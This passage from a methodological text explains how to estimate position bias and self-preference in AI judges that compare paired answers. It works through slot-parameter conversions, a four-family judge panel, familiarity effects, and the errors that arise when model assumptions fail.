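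The paper's slot parameter, β, is on a different scale from *b*. The paper adds β to the score of the answer in the first slot and subtracts β from the score of the other, so the log-odds between them move by 2β. A negative β means the judge favours the second slot. The table converts the estimates into the chance that a judge picks the second of two equally good answers, given that it names a winner. The last column shows the result of mistaking β for *b*.

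| Judge | β | *b* = 2β | Second slot wins | If β is mistaken for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 76% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 99% | 91% |

DeepSeek's estimate is compatible with no slot effect. Under Haiku's estimate, the first answer would need an advantage of 4.7 in log-odds to have an even chance of being chosen.

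The raw verdicts support the direction of these effects. GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both on 27, and Haiku's reversals were even more one-sided. The sizes are less certain. In a simulation with a known β of 2.0, the method's estimate settled at 1.40, which is 30% too small. The prior, which treats values far from zero as unlikely, may be one reason. If so, the method may also have underestimated Haiku's slot effect.

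The estimates also come from only one task and prompt. Xu and colleagues, whose position term is on the same scale as *b*, found −0.84 for GPT-4o-mini on their factual answers, fairly close to the −1.14 here. But they found +0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5, practically no slot effect. Their judges had to name a winner, and their answers were built from true and false statements, so either the format or the material could explain the difference.

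### A crossed panel of four families

Awuni and colleagues built a panel of four judges, one from each of four families. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 questions in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in total. Unlike in the two-judge example, every pair therefore has two judges from outside both families.

Averaged over the four families, judges gave their own family's answers 55.1% support. Differences in strength between families cancel in this average, because each family's advantage over another is added once and subtracted once. In the formula above, 55.1% corresponds to a *g* of about 0.2. That is probably too low, because Awuni and colleagues averaged the two orders before fitting their model. The judges picked the first slot 77.8% of the time, and with a slot effect that large, averaging the orders shrinks a small preference to about 69% of its size. Dividing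 0.2 by 0.69 gives a corrected *g* of roughly 0.3.

The same correction would change the comparison between judges. If Gemma's reversals come entirely from following position, it picks the first slot about 88% of the time, and a small preference would appear in its verdicts at only 42% of its actual size. Without the slot effect, Gemma's 54.3% support for its own family would be about 60%. Fitting all 9,312 original verdicts with one slot term per judge would be better than this rough adjustment, and the design already provides the comparisons this model needs.

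Awuni and colleagues test whether random variation alone could explain a judge's reversals. If the judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* in each order, independently, it reverses with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 50%. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts and Yi 53.4%, so both must have followed position to some extent. Llama and Qwen were below 50%, but they may also have followed position, because a moderate slot effect can produce the same rate.

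To check whether differences in quality explained the family preference, the team used pairs on which two human annotators agreed. Adding the human verdict to the model barely changed the family coefficient, which was 0.382 with the verdict and 0.370 without it. These coefficients differ from *g* because the paper compares support for a judge's own family with support for all other answers, including the opponents of its own family. The two annotators had agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so the check would miss small differences in quality.

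Familiarity explained more of the family effect. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to the statistical model, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not call familiarity the cause. The smaller coefficient also does not replace the larger one as the measure of bias. If judges favour their own family because its text is familiar, controlling for familiarity removes part of the preference that the test is meant to measure.

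The size of the effect also depends on which judges are on the panel. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average family preference from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1.

### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the slot effect is the same for every pair. If the effect varies, the model estimates roughly an average, and the size of the error depends on how the effect varies. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, but favours the first slot by 3 on half the questions and the second slot by 3 on the other half. Its own answers then win 52.3% of the time in each order, so the model would estimate no slot effect and an own-answer advantage of only 0.09. Repeated trials would expose the problem, because the judge's verdicts would change much more often when the order is reversed than when the same order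 is repeated.

Milder variation in the slot effect causes smaller errors. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let each judge's slot effect vary between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The typical error in the judges' average slot effects rose from 0.04 to 0.11, compared with 0.68 for a statistical model that ignored order. The rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

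**The slot effect does not depend on authorship.** Violating this assumption is more serious because it can produce apparent self-preference where none exists. In the earlier matched-control example, the judge's own answer and the substitute each had a disadvantage of 1, but their slot effects were 3 and 1. If the model uses one slot term for both comparisons, the best fit gives a slot effect of 1.79 and disadvantages of 0.41 for the judge's own answer and 1.46 for the substitute. The apparent self-preference is therefore 1.05 in log-odds, although the true value is zero.

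Adding a separate slot term for pairs that include the judge's own answer solves this. In the example, the model then recovers a disadvantage of 1 for both answers. If the estimate for the extra term is far from zero, the simpler model is wrong. Awuni and colleagues did not estimate such a term for families, although they could have done so from their verdicts.

Repeated verdicts on the same question are not independent, so counting them as separate observations makes the error bars too narrow. The same is true of verdicts on a pair judged in both orders. In an extreme case, if a judge sees each prompt ten times and gives the same verdict on it every time, counting all ten verdicts as new evidence makes the standard errors about three times too small.

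The remedy is to calculate standard errors by group. Awuni and colleagues grouped verdicts by question. Cai and colleagues grouped them by judge and pair of models, and in simulations with shared disturbances their 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals that treated every verdict as independent contained it less often as the number of verdicts grew.

The model assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality. Suppose A's answers have an advantage of 0.5, and judge A is twice as sensitive to quality as the others. Judge A's verdicts will show an advantage of 1.0, and the estimate of self-preference will include the extra 0.5. A sensitive judge whose own answers are weak would seem biased against itself. *DIAL* allows for such differences by estimating how strongly each judge follows the common ranking. In the panel of four families, self-preference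 did not rise with the strength of the judges' own answers, so this error probably did not produce the main result.

A Bradley–Terry model assumes that the judges' shared view of quality is right. A preference shared by the whole panel raises the favoured model's θ and disappears from that model's *g*, so it can hide self-preference, as it can with gold judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to bring ten judges' ratings closer to their average. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of their own models ranged from 38% below the other judges' average to 90% above it, though these percentages are hard to interpret because the ratings use the Elo system from chess, whose zero point is arbitrary. The correction reduced disagreement between judges, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it could reinforce a bias held by most of them.
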